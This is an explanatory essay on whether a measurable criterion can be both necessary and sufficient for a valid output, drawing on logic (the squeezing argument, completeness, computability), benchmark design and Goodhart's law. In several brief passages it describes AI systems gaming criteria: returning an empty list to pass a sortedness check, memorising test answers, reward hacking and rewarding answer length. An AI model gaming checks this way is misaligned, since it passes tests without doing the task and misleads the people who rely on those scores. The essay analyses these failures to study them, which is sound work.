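# Whether a Measurable Success Criterion Can Be Both Necessary and Sufficient for a Valid Output

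## What it means for a success criterion to be necessary and sufficient

A success criterion is a stated condition on outputs that someone uses to decide whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Examples include school answer keys, building codes and software test suites. An output is valid when it does what the task was meant to achieve, whether or not it passes any test. A criterion can therefore reject a valid output, as when an answer key omits a pupil's right answer, or accept an invalid one, as when a program passes every test but doesn't do what its first customer needs. The question is whether a measurable criterion can be both necessary, so that it accepts every valid output, and sufficient, so that it accepts no invalid one. This question belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge, and is older than computers, but much of the recent evidence comes from people who grade and train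 AI systems, because they need automatic verdicts on very large numbers of outputs.

In logic, a necessary condition for something is one it cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life, though they are not sufficient. Another of its examples is the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, a set of church bells in London. Being born in that area is therefore both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. According to the same entry, the two terms are surprisingly hard to define, partly because the word "if" behaves oddly in ordinary sentences. Defining them in terms of sets avoids most of that difficulty.

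### Two sets and two kinds of error

Let V be the set of valid outputs for some task, and let C be the set of outputs that a criterion accepts. The criterion is sufficient when C lies inside V (C ⊆ V), so that only valid outputs meet it. It is necessary when V lies inside C (V ⊆ C), so that every valid output meets it. When the two sets coincide (C = V) the criterion is exact. Any single output then falls into one of four boxes:

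| | The criterion accepts it | The criterion rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is valid** | Correct acceptance | False rejection: the criterion is not necessary |
| **The output is invalid** | False acceptance: the criterion is not sufficient | Correct rejection |

One entry in either error box is enough to show that a criterion is not exact.

If a criterion is sufficient, any output that passes is valid, but one that fails may be valid too. If a criterion is necessary, any output that fails is invalid, but one that passes may be invalid too. Slides from a University of Washington course on program analysis make the same distinction between two kinds of software-checking tools. Verification tools can report "program is right" or "program might be wrong". Linters, which scan code for known bad patterns, can report "program is wrong" or "program might be right". An ideal tool would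 always report either "program is right" or "program is wrong".

It is easy to make a criterion necessary or sufficient, but hard to make it both. A criterion that accepts everything is necessary, and one that rejects everything is sufficient, since it never accepts an invalid output. *Soundness and completeness*, by the software engineer Bertrand Meyer, gives the example of a bank that could end card fraud by declining every payment. Adding conditions to a criterion can only shrink C, the set of outputs it accepts, which removes false acceptances but risks creating false rejections. Dropping conditions does the reverse.

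The two errors also hide each other in a total. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, works this out for a system that attempts a task within a fixed budget of computation:

P(passes the test) − P(meets the goal) = P(false acceptance) − P(false rejection)

The share of outputs that pass a criterion can equal the share that are valid even when passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. The outputs that pass are the correct acceptances plus the false acceptances, and the valid outputs are the correct acceptances plus the false rejections, so the two totals match whenever there are as many false acceptances as false rejections. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, a criterion correctly accepts 60, wrongly accepts 10 and wrongly rejects 10. Then 70 outputs pass and 70 are valid, but 20 of the verdicts are wrong.

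Logicians and computer scientists often call a sufficient criterion "sound" and a necessary one "complete", as Sunehag does, but usage varies. Meyer describes a program analyser as sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports nothing else. When a reader commented that he had the definitions the wrong way round, Meyer replied that they match the logicians' definitions if one takes the analyser's claim to be "this program is fine". Yannis Smaragdakis, of the University of Athens, teaches that an analysis is sound when its claim implies the truth. A sound tool that claims to have found a bug therefore raises no false alarms, while a sound tool that certifies programs as free of some kind of bug misses no bugs of that kind. "Necessary" and "sufficient" are safer words because their direction is clear once the valid outputs are defined.

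### Sorting 3, 1, 2

Take the task of sorting the list 3, 1, 2 into ascending order. There is one valid output, the list 1, 2, 3.

When the task is to sort a list, "the output is in ascending order" is a necessary criterion because the valid output meets it, but it is not sufficient. The list 7, 8, 9 meets it even if the input contained other numbers, and so does the empty list, which has no neighbours in the wrong order. Returning the empty list also takes less work than sorting, so a system rewarded for meeting the criterion might do that instead.

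A criterion that is both necessary and sufficient is that the output be in ascending order and a rearrangement of the input, meaning that it contains each number exactly as many times as the input does. This works for 3, 1, 2 and for any other finite list of numbers. Each of the two conditions is necessary, but neither is sufficient alone, since 7, 8, 9 is in ascending order and 3, 1, 2 is a rearrangement of itself. The criterion has to count repetitions because 1, 1, 2, 3 is also in ascending order and contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and no others. Requiring only those two properties would exclude 7, 8, 9 and the empty list but still accept 1, 1, 2, 3.

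Another criterion compares the output with a reference output prepared in advance. For 3, 1, 2, matching the reference is also both necessary and sufficient, because there is only one valid list. But if the task is to sort people's records by age and two of the people are 30, either may come first, so there are two valid outputs and the reference can be only one of them. Matching the reference is then sufficient, provided that the reference is correct, but it is not necessary, because the comparison rejects the other valid order. If ten people share an age, there are 3,628,800 correct ways to order their records, and the comparison accepts only one.

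Some criteria are neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose a sorting program's output is judged by whether each number is larger than the one before it. For the input 3, 1, 3, the valid output 1, 3, 3 fails this criterion because 3 repeats, so the criterion isn't necessary. The empty list meets it, having no numbers to compare, but isn't a valid output, so the criterion isn't sufficient either.

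These verdicts depend on what the person who set the task wanted. Someone who has already arranged the records by surname may want people of the same age to stay in surname order. Then only one of the orders is valid, and comparison with a reference that keeps surname order becomes exact because V has changed, even though the criterion has not. Meyer makes the point with unreachable code. If an analyser wrongly marks some live code as dead, a style checker built on it will merely annoy a programmer, but a compiler built on it will delete code that the program needs. He writes that deciding which outcomes are desirable is a human and subjective matter, and that the definitions become unambiguous only after someone has decided.

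Suppose the task is instead to write a program that sorts any list. A natural criterion is that the program returns 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. This criterion is necessary because every valid program passes, but it is not sufficient because a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 also passes. Sunehag describes the general case, a lookup program that stores the right answers to a finite set of tests and returns a wrong answer for some other input.

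### Why the word "measurable" carries the dispute

The criterion "the output is valid" is exact (both necessary and sufficient) for every task, because the outputs that meet it are the valid outputs by definition. But it is useless to anyone who does not already know which outputs are valid. The substantive claim is that some measurable criterion is exact. A criterion is measurable if a finite procedure can decide whether an output meets it, using what people can observe and resources that someone can supply. For example, "an expert judged the output valid" is measurable, but whether it is exact depends on the expert.

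People who argue about whether a success criterion can be both necessary and sufficient often fail to separate three questions: whether such a criterion exists, whether anyone can know that a given criterion meets both conditions, and whether anyone has the resources to apply it.

An exact criterion can exist, at least in a thin sense, even when nobody can use it. There are finitely many essays of at most a thousand words on a set question. If each one definitely is or is not a good answer, then a complete list of the good answers exists, and looking an essay up in that list is a finite procedure that never errs. Nobody could compile the list, so it is of little help to a teacher.

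In some cases, no measurable criterion is both necessary and sufficient. This happens when there is no fact of the matter about whether certain outputs are good, so V has no definite boundary. It also happens when the task is to write a program, of any length, that eventually stops running. Each program either stops or does not, but the halting problem shows that no procedure can correctly decide which for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Meyer concludes that soundness and completeness cannot both be achieved for any sufficiently interesting problem, which is too broad if taken as a claim about outputs in general. The theorem concerns programs and does not rule out a correct check of whether a finite list is in order. Meyer also notes that, despite the halting result, tools can give correct answers about particular programs,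 and that existing tools do so for very large classes of them.

A criterion can be necessary and sufficient without anyone knowing it. Suppose a grader compares records sorted by age with a reference output, and no two people in the file share an age. Only one order is correct, so the comparison is necessary and sufficient for that file. But a grader who has not checked for ties has no grounds for thinking so, and may be wrong about the next file. A single false acceptance proves that a criterion is not sufficient, but a thousand correct verdicts do not prove that it is, since the next output might be the exception. Certainty requires an argument that covers all possible outputs. Sorting has one, because "in ascending order and a rearrangement of the input" is what people mean by sorting a list. Few tasks have a definition that short, and even here someone has to know that the person asking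 wanted ascending order and did not care how ties were ordered.

A criterion determines which outputs pass but not how to check them, and one procedure may be practical when another is too slow to use. For example, a program could check that one list of 20 different numbers is a rearrangement of another by generating every rearrangement of the first and looking for the second. There are about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. Comparing how often each number occurs in the two lists gives the same answer almost at once.

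A test can be unsafe as well as expensive and slow. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. The direct way to find out whether a drug works is to give it to the patient, who may die before the result is known. Petri dish experiments are safe, but they are only a proxy for the drug's effect in a person and may not predict it. The paper applies this trade-off to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The most direct test of an alignment method would be to release a very powerful system and see whether catastrophe follows. That might be highly informative, but nobody could responsibly do it.

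People can easily mistake a result about one of these questions for a result about another. The undecidability of the halting problem means that certain exact procedures do not exist, but it gives no reason to doubt a check that a list is sorted. Evidence that graders make mistakes affects whether anyone knows the graders' criterion to be exact, but it does not settle whether a better criterion exists.

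### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in 2024. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction as a spectrum. Sorting is at the crisp end. Crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as identifying the objects in an image or working out what a research paper implies, lack clear evaluation criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree.

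In the image example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, but few people could write down what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues call a task like this fuzzy but easy to supervise. They reserve "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they think much of scientific research is of this kind. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then special relativity.

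Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" to mean hard to evaluate, which would seem to leave out the photograph of the bus. Griffin suggests that a lack of safe feedback on outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. He also observes that some fuzzy outputs have effects that people can measure later. It is hard to say whether a document on company culture is well written, but it might show up in profits. (So might a great many other things, which makes profit a poor test of any one document.)

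The label therefore covers several different problems. Where experts would still disagree with all the facts in front of them, there may be no exact criterion to find. In the bus example, people can apply a nearly exact criterion but cannot put it into words. The physicists largely agreed with one another but were wrong because they lacked knowledge, and Griffin's tests are unsafe to run. Even when a task is crisp, the criterion in use may not be exact. Writing code is on the crisp list, but code is usually graded by running it on a finite set of tests, which a program that merely prints 1, 2, 3 can sometimes pass.

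People disagree about how far the sorting example generalises. The most optimistic view is that any well-defined task has an exact criterion, which people can find by specifying the task carefully enough. Others reply that a criterion may fit well at first but stop fitting once someone searches hard for outputs that score well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Sceptics think no fixed criterion fully captures validity, because people always want more from a task than they managed to write down. Many engineers think a criterion need not be exact, and is good enough when its errors are rare and do little harm in the intended use.

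## The view that exact criteria can be had for well-defined tasks

The optimistic view is easiest to defend for tasks where a checkable relation defines the valid outputs. In Sudoku, for example, a solution fills the blank cells of a partly completed nine-by-nine grid so that each row, each column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains the numbers 1 to 9. A checker confirms that all 27 of these groups meet the rule and that the printed numbers are unchanged. A grid is a solution if and only if it passes, because the check applies the definition of a solution, so we can trust it without a long record of correct verdicts.

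Factoring works in the same way. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The answer 83 and 97 is valid because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and a single multiplication shows whether any other such pair is valid. Without the words "greater than 1", the pair 1 and 8,051 would also pass, which doesn't help someone who wants to break the number up. If the task asks for prime factors, the checker also has to test whether each number is prime, which computers can do quickly.

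Proofs in a formal system are the most important case. A formal system has fixed axioms and fixed rules. A proof is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. One common rule lets a proof add "B" once it contains "A" and "if A then B". A checker compares the shapes of the symbols line by line, without needing to understand what they mean. The logician Georg Kreisel called this formal rigour. Dean and Kurokawa (2021) explain in *On the methodology of informal rigour* that he credited Alan Turing with making the idea of a formal rule precise.

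In all three tasks, an output y is valid for a problem x, by definition, exactly when a relation R(x, y) holds. A finite procedure decides whether it holds. So an exact criterion exists, people can tell it is exact from the task's definition, and applying it is practical.

### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

A Sudoku with 30 printed numbers has 51 blank cells, and there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them with the numbers 1 to 9. A good solver rules out nearly all of these without trying them, but it still has to search, while a checker examines only one grid. Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the primes in order tests 22 that fail before reaching 83, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. The difference in work grows with the size of the number. No publicly known method would let today's computers factor the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes in any practical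 time, but they can multiply the primes in a fraction of a second.

The solver has to find an output that works, while the checker is given one. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes (2012), in *Validity, the Squeezing Argument and Alternative Semantic Systems*, describe the same asymmetry in logic. A single derivation shows that an argument is valid, and a single counterexample shows that it is invalid. Showing that there is no derivation, or no counterexample, requires ruling out every candidate. People with limited powers can handle a claim that something exists much more easily than a claim about everything.

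How easily an answer can be checked depends on what the task requires. The answer "this puzzle has no solution" gives a grader no solution to check, so the grader may have to search as hard as a solver would. Logic has a more extreme example. A computer can check any proposed proof in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some"), but Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every formula, whether a proof exists. A grader can therefore mark "give a proof of this formula" exactly, but can't reliably mark yes-or-no answers to "is this formula provable?" for all formulas.

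*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, uses everyday examples to compare the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

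Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and good test cases save a grader from reading a program line by line. But keys and tests can contain mistakes, and the check is only as reliable as they are. Some of his examples seem easy to check because the check covers less than the task requires. He suggests that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working properly, but a layperson who sees the photographs load can't tell whether the site is leaking passwords.

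### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Sudoku comes with written rules. Many other notions don't, and people learn what a valid argument is, or a computable function, from rough explanations and a few clear examples. It might seem that nobody could prove anything about the exact boundary of such a notion. In a paper published in 1967, Kreisel gave an argument that does so for logical validity, and philosophers have since turned it into a general method. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets it out as follows. Let I be the informal notion, and look for two precisely defined conditions, S and N, such that:

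1. whatever is S is I (S is plainly sufficient for I);
2. whatever is I is N (N is plainly necessary for I);
3. whatever is N is S.

The first two statements come from thinking about what people mean by I. The last relates two precise conditions, so mathematicians can try to prove it as an ordinary theorem. If they succeed, then S ⊆ I ⊆ N ⊆ S, so the three sets are identical. The informal notion therefore has a sharp boundary, which either precise condition defines.

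The argument works only if we can prove that the necessary condition, N, implies the sufficient condition, S. Smith's example of a failure is the word "tall". Being over five foot is necessary for a man to be tall, and being over seven foot is sufficient. But many men are between five and seven foot, so meeting the necessary condition does not imply meeting the sufficient one.

Kreisel's own case was validity in first-order logic. An argument is informally valid in his sense if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, no matter what the world contains or how one reinterprets the names and predicates. This explanation is loose because it leaves open, for example, how large a collection of things one may consider.

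S can be "has a derivation in a standard proof system". Each rule of the system preserves validity, so a chain of rules does too, and every argument with a derivation is therefore informally valid. N can be "has no counterexample among the structures of set theory", where a structure is a set of objects with an interpretation of the names and predicates. An argument with such a counterexample clearly isn't valid. For example, "Some whales sing, and some singers are human, so some whales are human" has a counterexample in which "whale" means "even number", "singer" means "number greater than 10" and "human" means "odd number". The premises are then true and the conclusion is false, so the argument's form is invalid.

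The remaining step, from N to S, is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. He had proved in his 1929 dissertation that every first-order argument with no set-theoretic counterexample has a derivation. Derivability, informal validity and truth in all set-theoretic models therefore apply to exactly the same arguments.

Gödel's completeness theorem rules out the possibility that an argument holds in every structure that is a set but fails in some larger one. That possibility arises because the collection of all sets is too large to be a set itself. By the theorem, if no structure that is a set provides a counterexample, the argument has a derivation, whose rules preserve truth in structures of any size. People who distrust large sets can use a more modest N, such as Smith's "has no counterexample in the natural numbers", which Gödel's proof also covers. Dean and Kurokawa add that the theorem needs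 only weak assumptions about which sets exist, so the conclusion doesn't rest on any disputed part of set theory.

This strengthens the case for checking proofs. A proof checker applies the rules of a formal system, and someone could fairly ask whether those rules match what people mean by a valid argument. For first-order logic they do, because an argument is informally valid if and only if it has a proof that would pass. Validity still can't be measured in every case, since Church's result shows that no procedure can sort all arguments into valid and invalid.

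### Which notion the argument pins down

Philosophers disagree about what Kreisel showed. Hartry Field, in a 2008 book, took the argument to be about the ordinary, intuitive notion of validity. Smith replies that no intuitive notion is definite enough for the argument to apply to it. People's untrained ideas conflict, for example, on whether "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, and on whether everything follows from a contradiction, as in classical logic, or the premises must be relevant to the conclusion.

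Smith instead distinguishes three levels. The lowest is a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. The middle level is a notion that people have sharpened but still state informally, such as validity in virtue of form. The top level consists of formal definitions. The squeezing argument connects the middle level with the top one. It can't show that the sharpened notion is what everyone had in mind all along, since people could have developed the jumble in other directions. Smith is surprised by how little sharpening is needed to fix the notion's boundary. For instance, nobody has to settle how large a structure may be.

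Dean and Kurokawa agree that Kreisel wasn't analysing everyday speech, but they think he had in mind a notion that mathematicians had used since at least the mid-nineteenth century. Kreisel denied that this notion had been vague before his argument related it to the formal ones. They also question the common reading, shared by Smith, that the informal notion differs from the formal one only by allowing structures too large to be sets. The distinction between sets and larger collections dates from around 1900, so it can hardly define what mathematicians meant decades earlier.

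If Kreisel was right, mathematicians already had a definite notion, and he identified exactly what it covers. On Smith's account, mathematicians settled part of what it covers themselves when they made the notion more precise. Someone who believes in exact criteria can accept either account, although on Smith's the result depends partly on a choice, made outside the proof, about what to make precise.

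### Extending the argument to computability

Smith applies the method to algorithms in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010). Informally, a function is algorithmically computable if someone could work out its values by following simple instructions step by step, without ingenuity and with no limit on time or paper. Church's Thesis is the claim that these functions are exactly the recursive functions, a class with a precise mathematical definition. Its defenders usually offer good evidence that falls short of proof. Nobody has found a counterexample, and several quite different precise definitions give the same class.

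Smith takes "is recursive" as S. Every recursive function has a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A person with enough time could follow that program by hand.

Finding N is harder. Turing's account of computation is too strict to be a necessary condition, because it fixes the shape of the workspace in advance, while people doing sums on paper add scratch pages and throw them away. Smith therefore borrows a looser set of conditions from Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii. The workspace can be any finite network of cells, and it can grow. The alphabet of symbols and the list of instructions must be finite, each step may alter only a patch of limited size, and the next step must begin within a limited distance of the last. These limits can be as large as one likes, provided they stay fixed for a given algorithm.

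N is too broad to define an algorithm, since it would count rearranging a galaxy as a simple step. That breadth does no harm, because N only has to include every real algorithm. A standard theorem then shows that every function computable under these conditions is recursive, which completes the squeeze.

Smith thinks this amounts to a proof of Church's Thesis, and admits that few people agree with him. The mathematician Timothy Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a discussion on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, gives the main reason for not calling it a proof. The theorem concerns only precise notions, and to learn anything about the informal notion, someone has to affirm that it lies between them, a step Chow says isn't mathematical. Smith's defence is that mathematicians already accept proofs that include such a step. Textbooks prove,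 for example, that some algorithmically computable functions fall outside a smaller class called the primitive recursive functions, and call the result a theorem.

The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Kreisel spoke of "philosophical proof", and Dean and Kurokawa think he treated the two linking statements as something like axioms about the informal notion. Chow is right that no theorem can establish them. Still, they are much easier to judge than Church's Thesis as a whole. It is easy to see that a person could follow a Turing machine's program, and that no algorithm needs infinitely many symbols.

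### How far the method reaches

The statement that I implies N is less certain in other cases. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes examine Aristotle's syllogisms, arguments built from sentences such as "All x are y" and "Some x are not y". Logicians have interpreted these sentences in at least four ways, using families of non-empty sets, algebraic orderings, first-order models and a scheme of Leibniz's that assigns a pair of numbers to each term. A completeness theorem links the same deductive system to each interpretation, so such a theorem alone can't determine which to use as N. Yet the four differ on which arguments are valid in languages richer than Aristotle's, and Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes conclude that they can't all be adequate accounts of validity. They accept that the squeeze may work where there are strong independent reasons for choosing one interpretation.

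The damage is limited for the syllogisms themselves, because all four interpretations match the same deductive system and so agree about every argument in Aristotle's language. The verdicts on those arguments hold if any one of the four is a genuine necessary condition. The danger is in applying one of the interpretations to a wider class of arguments.

Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, make the related complaint that several informal notions may fit between the same S and N, so squeezing arguments fail to capture any single one. Bezerra (2025), in *Logics, Interpretations and Informal Rigor*, names three for first-order logic. The first is Kreisel's truth in all structures. The other two come from the philosopher Stewart Shapiro. On one, an argument is valid if the meanings of its logical words make it impossible for the premises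 to be true and the conclusion false. On the other, it is valid if a gap-free chain of legitimate steps leads from premises to conclusion.

This matters a good deal for understanding what validity is, but less for finding an exact criterion. A criterion only has to accept the right outputs, and within first-order logic all three notions accept the same arguments. They no longer all accept the same arguments in second-order logic, which also allows statements about all properties of things. That logic has no completeness theorem on its standard interpretation, so the squeezing argument can't be run there in its ordinary form.

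The method has succeeded only in logic and mathematics, where mathematicians can hope to prove that anything meeting the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one. A teacher could perhaps name a condition that guarantees a good essay and another that every good essay meets, but many essays would meet the second without meeting the first, so no such proof would be possible.

### Verifier's law

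People who train AI systems have a practical reason to look for tasks like Sudoku. Wei proposes a "verifier's law," which states that training AI on a task gets easier in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He calls a task verifiable if it has five properties.

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees about what the good solutions are.
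- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** many solutions can go through the check at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each and adjusts to favour what scored well. He thinks a network learns most when these properties hold, because training can then take many steps and each step provides a lot of information.

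Despite its name, the law is a conjecture about training. Wei gives no scale for measuring either ease or verifiability, so "proportional" is imprecise. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmark record contains few tasks that are hard to verify, and it can't show how much worse AI would have done on them.

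The law doesn't require exact criteria either. Speed and scale concern the time and effort that checking takes, and "low noise" means only a close correlation, which a criterion can have and still be wrong in some cases. Wei gives "Find the smallest outer hexagon that fits 11 unit hexagons" as an example of a problem with all five properties. It is easy to check that a given arrangement fits and to see which of two arrangements is smaller. It is harder to check that an arrangement is the smallest possible, because that is a claim about every possible arrangement. The score that guides the search is therefore reliable for comparing arrangements, but it doesn't show whether the search has found the smallest one.

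### Writing a task that two experts would grade alike

Designers of AI benchmarks try to set nearly exact success criteria for tasks much messier than Sudoku. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes how contributors do this for Terminal Bench, which tests AI agents on practical command-line tasks, and sets seven requirements. A task must be verifiable, well specified, solvable, difficult for a good reason, realistic enough that a professional would recognise it as paid work, and robust, meaning it behaves the same way over time and on any adequate machine. The verifier must also grade only the outcome, not how the agent reached it.

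His standard for "verifiable" requires a program that is "all-but-guaranteed to detect errors and all-but-guaranteed to ...". Passing the program's check should therefore be very nearly sufficient and very nearly necessary for a solution to be correct. He tells reviewers to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun".

Bercovich suggests, as a rough guide, that a task is well specified if two experts could each write a verifier from its description and anyone who passed one verifier would also pass the other. This test is good at exposing ambiguity. If the task is to sort people's records by age, one expert might require surname order for ties while the other accepts any order. Some outputs would then pass only one verifier, so the description needs to state whether the order of ties matters.

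A verifier can pass this test without being exact. In Kreisel's argument, the two precise conditions coincide, and one is plainly sufficient and the other plainly necessary. Interchangeability shows only that the verifiers agree, not that either condition is sufficient or necessary. Two experts who share a blind spot will write verifiers that agree perfectly and make the same mistakes.

Experts also rely on assumptions that nobody writes down. Bercovich recalls an AI judge that rated an instruction insufficient because one test depended on the assumption that a person was less than three metres tall. He thinks the assumption was perfectly reasonable. Even a "complete" description therefore relies partly on the reader's common sense.

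Much of the advice is about verifiers that reject good work. Authors often base a verifier on their own solution, so it rejects other correct solutions. Some verifiers check that a particular software library is installed even though the task doesn't require it. To find such mistakes, contributors run AI agents on the task, read what the agents tried and look for correct approaches that the verifier rejected. Bercovich calls this a discovery process. A Sudoku checker doesn't need one, because its author can take the criterion directly from the rules.

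The work on some tasks has taken months of discussion and well over forty hours of effort by an author and a reviewer. Bercovich says that domain experts are very good at finding problems in a task but can rarely certify that it is correct.

He also describes a shortcut for instructions that allow several reasonable approaches. Instead of extending the verifier to accept them all, the author can tighten the instruction to allow only some. This is usually simpler, but it improves the fit between verifier and task by changing the task. If the person who wanted the records sorted didn't care about ties, an instruction to use surname order makes grading easier with little downside. In other cases, the tighter instruction excludes work the person would have been glad to have.

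Defenders of exact criteria have to concede that a criterion is exact relative to the task as someone has stated it. This is true even in logic. Intuitionists, who accept a mathematical statement only when they have a constructive proof of it, reject the classical principle that every statement is either true or false. Bezerra explains that a squeezing argument can be given for their notion of validity as well as for the classical one. Each side can then have an exact account of validity and still disagree about whether "A or not A" is valid, because they made the notion precise in different ways before giving the squeezing argument.

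A precise specification doesn't help if it describes the wrong thing. Bercovich notes that when a task comes with a full page of exact requirements, an AI system has usually written them and nobody has checked the details, so the requirements can be precise and still wrong. Similarly, a formal proof can be flawless but prove a slightly different statement from the one the mathematician intended.

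## The view that optimisation breaks measured criteria

Goodhart's law, the tendency of a criterion to stop tracking what it is meant to measure when it is optimised hard, dates from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about attempts to steer the British economy by controlling the money supply. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes his 1975 remark that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank may notice that the money supply and spending rise together, and try to control spending through the money supply. Banks and borrowers then change what they do, and spending and the money supply stop moving together.

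The social scientist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion about social statistics, and Manheim thinks Campbell reached it first (*Building Less Flawed Metrics*, 2020). Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it measures. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions asked. Students then ask questions to get the marks, and the class may learn less than before.

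Most people know the idea in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating Goodhart's remark in 1996 and Strathern with popularising it a year later.

Optimisation mainly threatens a criterion's sufficiency, because someone who searches for outputs that pass will tend to find invalid ones among them, but has no reason to look for valid outputs that fail.

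### Four mechanisms

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

The regressional mechanism operates whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players, because skill and coordination matter too.

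In the extremal mechanism, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Among people of ordinary height, there is no sign that more height would eventually make someone worse at basketball.

In the adversarial mechanism, people deliberately exploit the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

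The causal mechanism operates when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s is a well-known example. After a heart attack, many people have extra, irregular heartbeats, and people with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats had already been suppressed by such a drug, and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

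Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to the placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats in all of these patients before the main trial began, so suppression was not sufficient for a treatment to work. The beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, which the drugs did not repair, and the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms.

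Medical researchers call a measurement like this a surrogate endpoint, because it stands in for the outcome that patients care about. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid one: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main requirement can be written as

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

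A valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment they received does not help us predict how they will fare. The surrogate in CAST failed this requirement, since the drugs improved it but more patients died.

Few surrogates meet this condition, because most treatments act on the body in several ways. Thomas Fleming and David DeMets reviewed the evidence in 1996 and concluded that effects on surrogates often do not predict effects on clinical outcomes, and that surrogates are rarely validated rigorously. Validation also requires trials that measure the true outcome, an expense researchers hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts differently.

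The causal mechanism can operate without anyone cheating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how it could arise in a model trained to score written answers. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, the model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true values G drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test measures M = G + ξ, where ξ is noise independent of G with the same distribution. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

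The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Measured scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best one averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because true value and noise vary equally, each contributes half of a given score on average, and the winner's true value averages about 2.3. Selecting by true value instead would yield a candidate averaging about 3.2.

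The test is useful, since a randomly chosen candidate has an average true value of 0, while a true value of 2.3 would typically rank about eleventh out of the thousand. But the winning score is misleading, and anyone who relies on it will expect twice the value they get.

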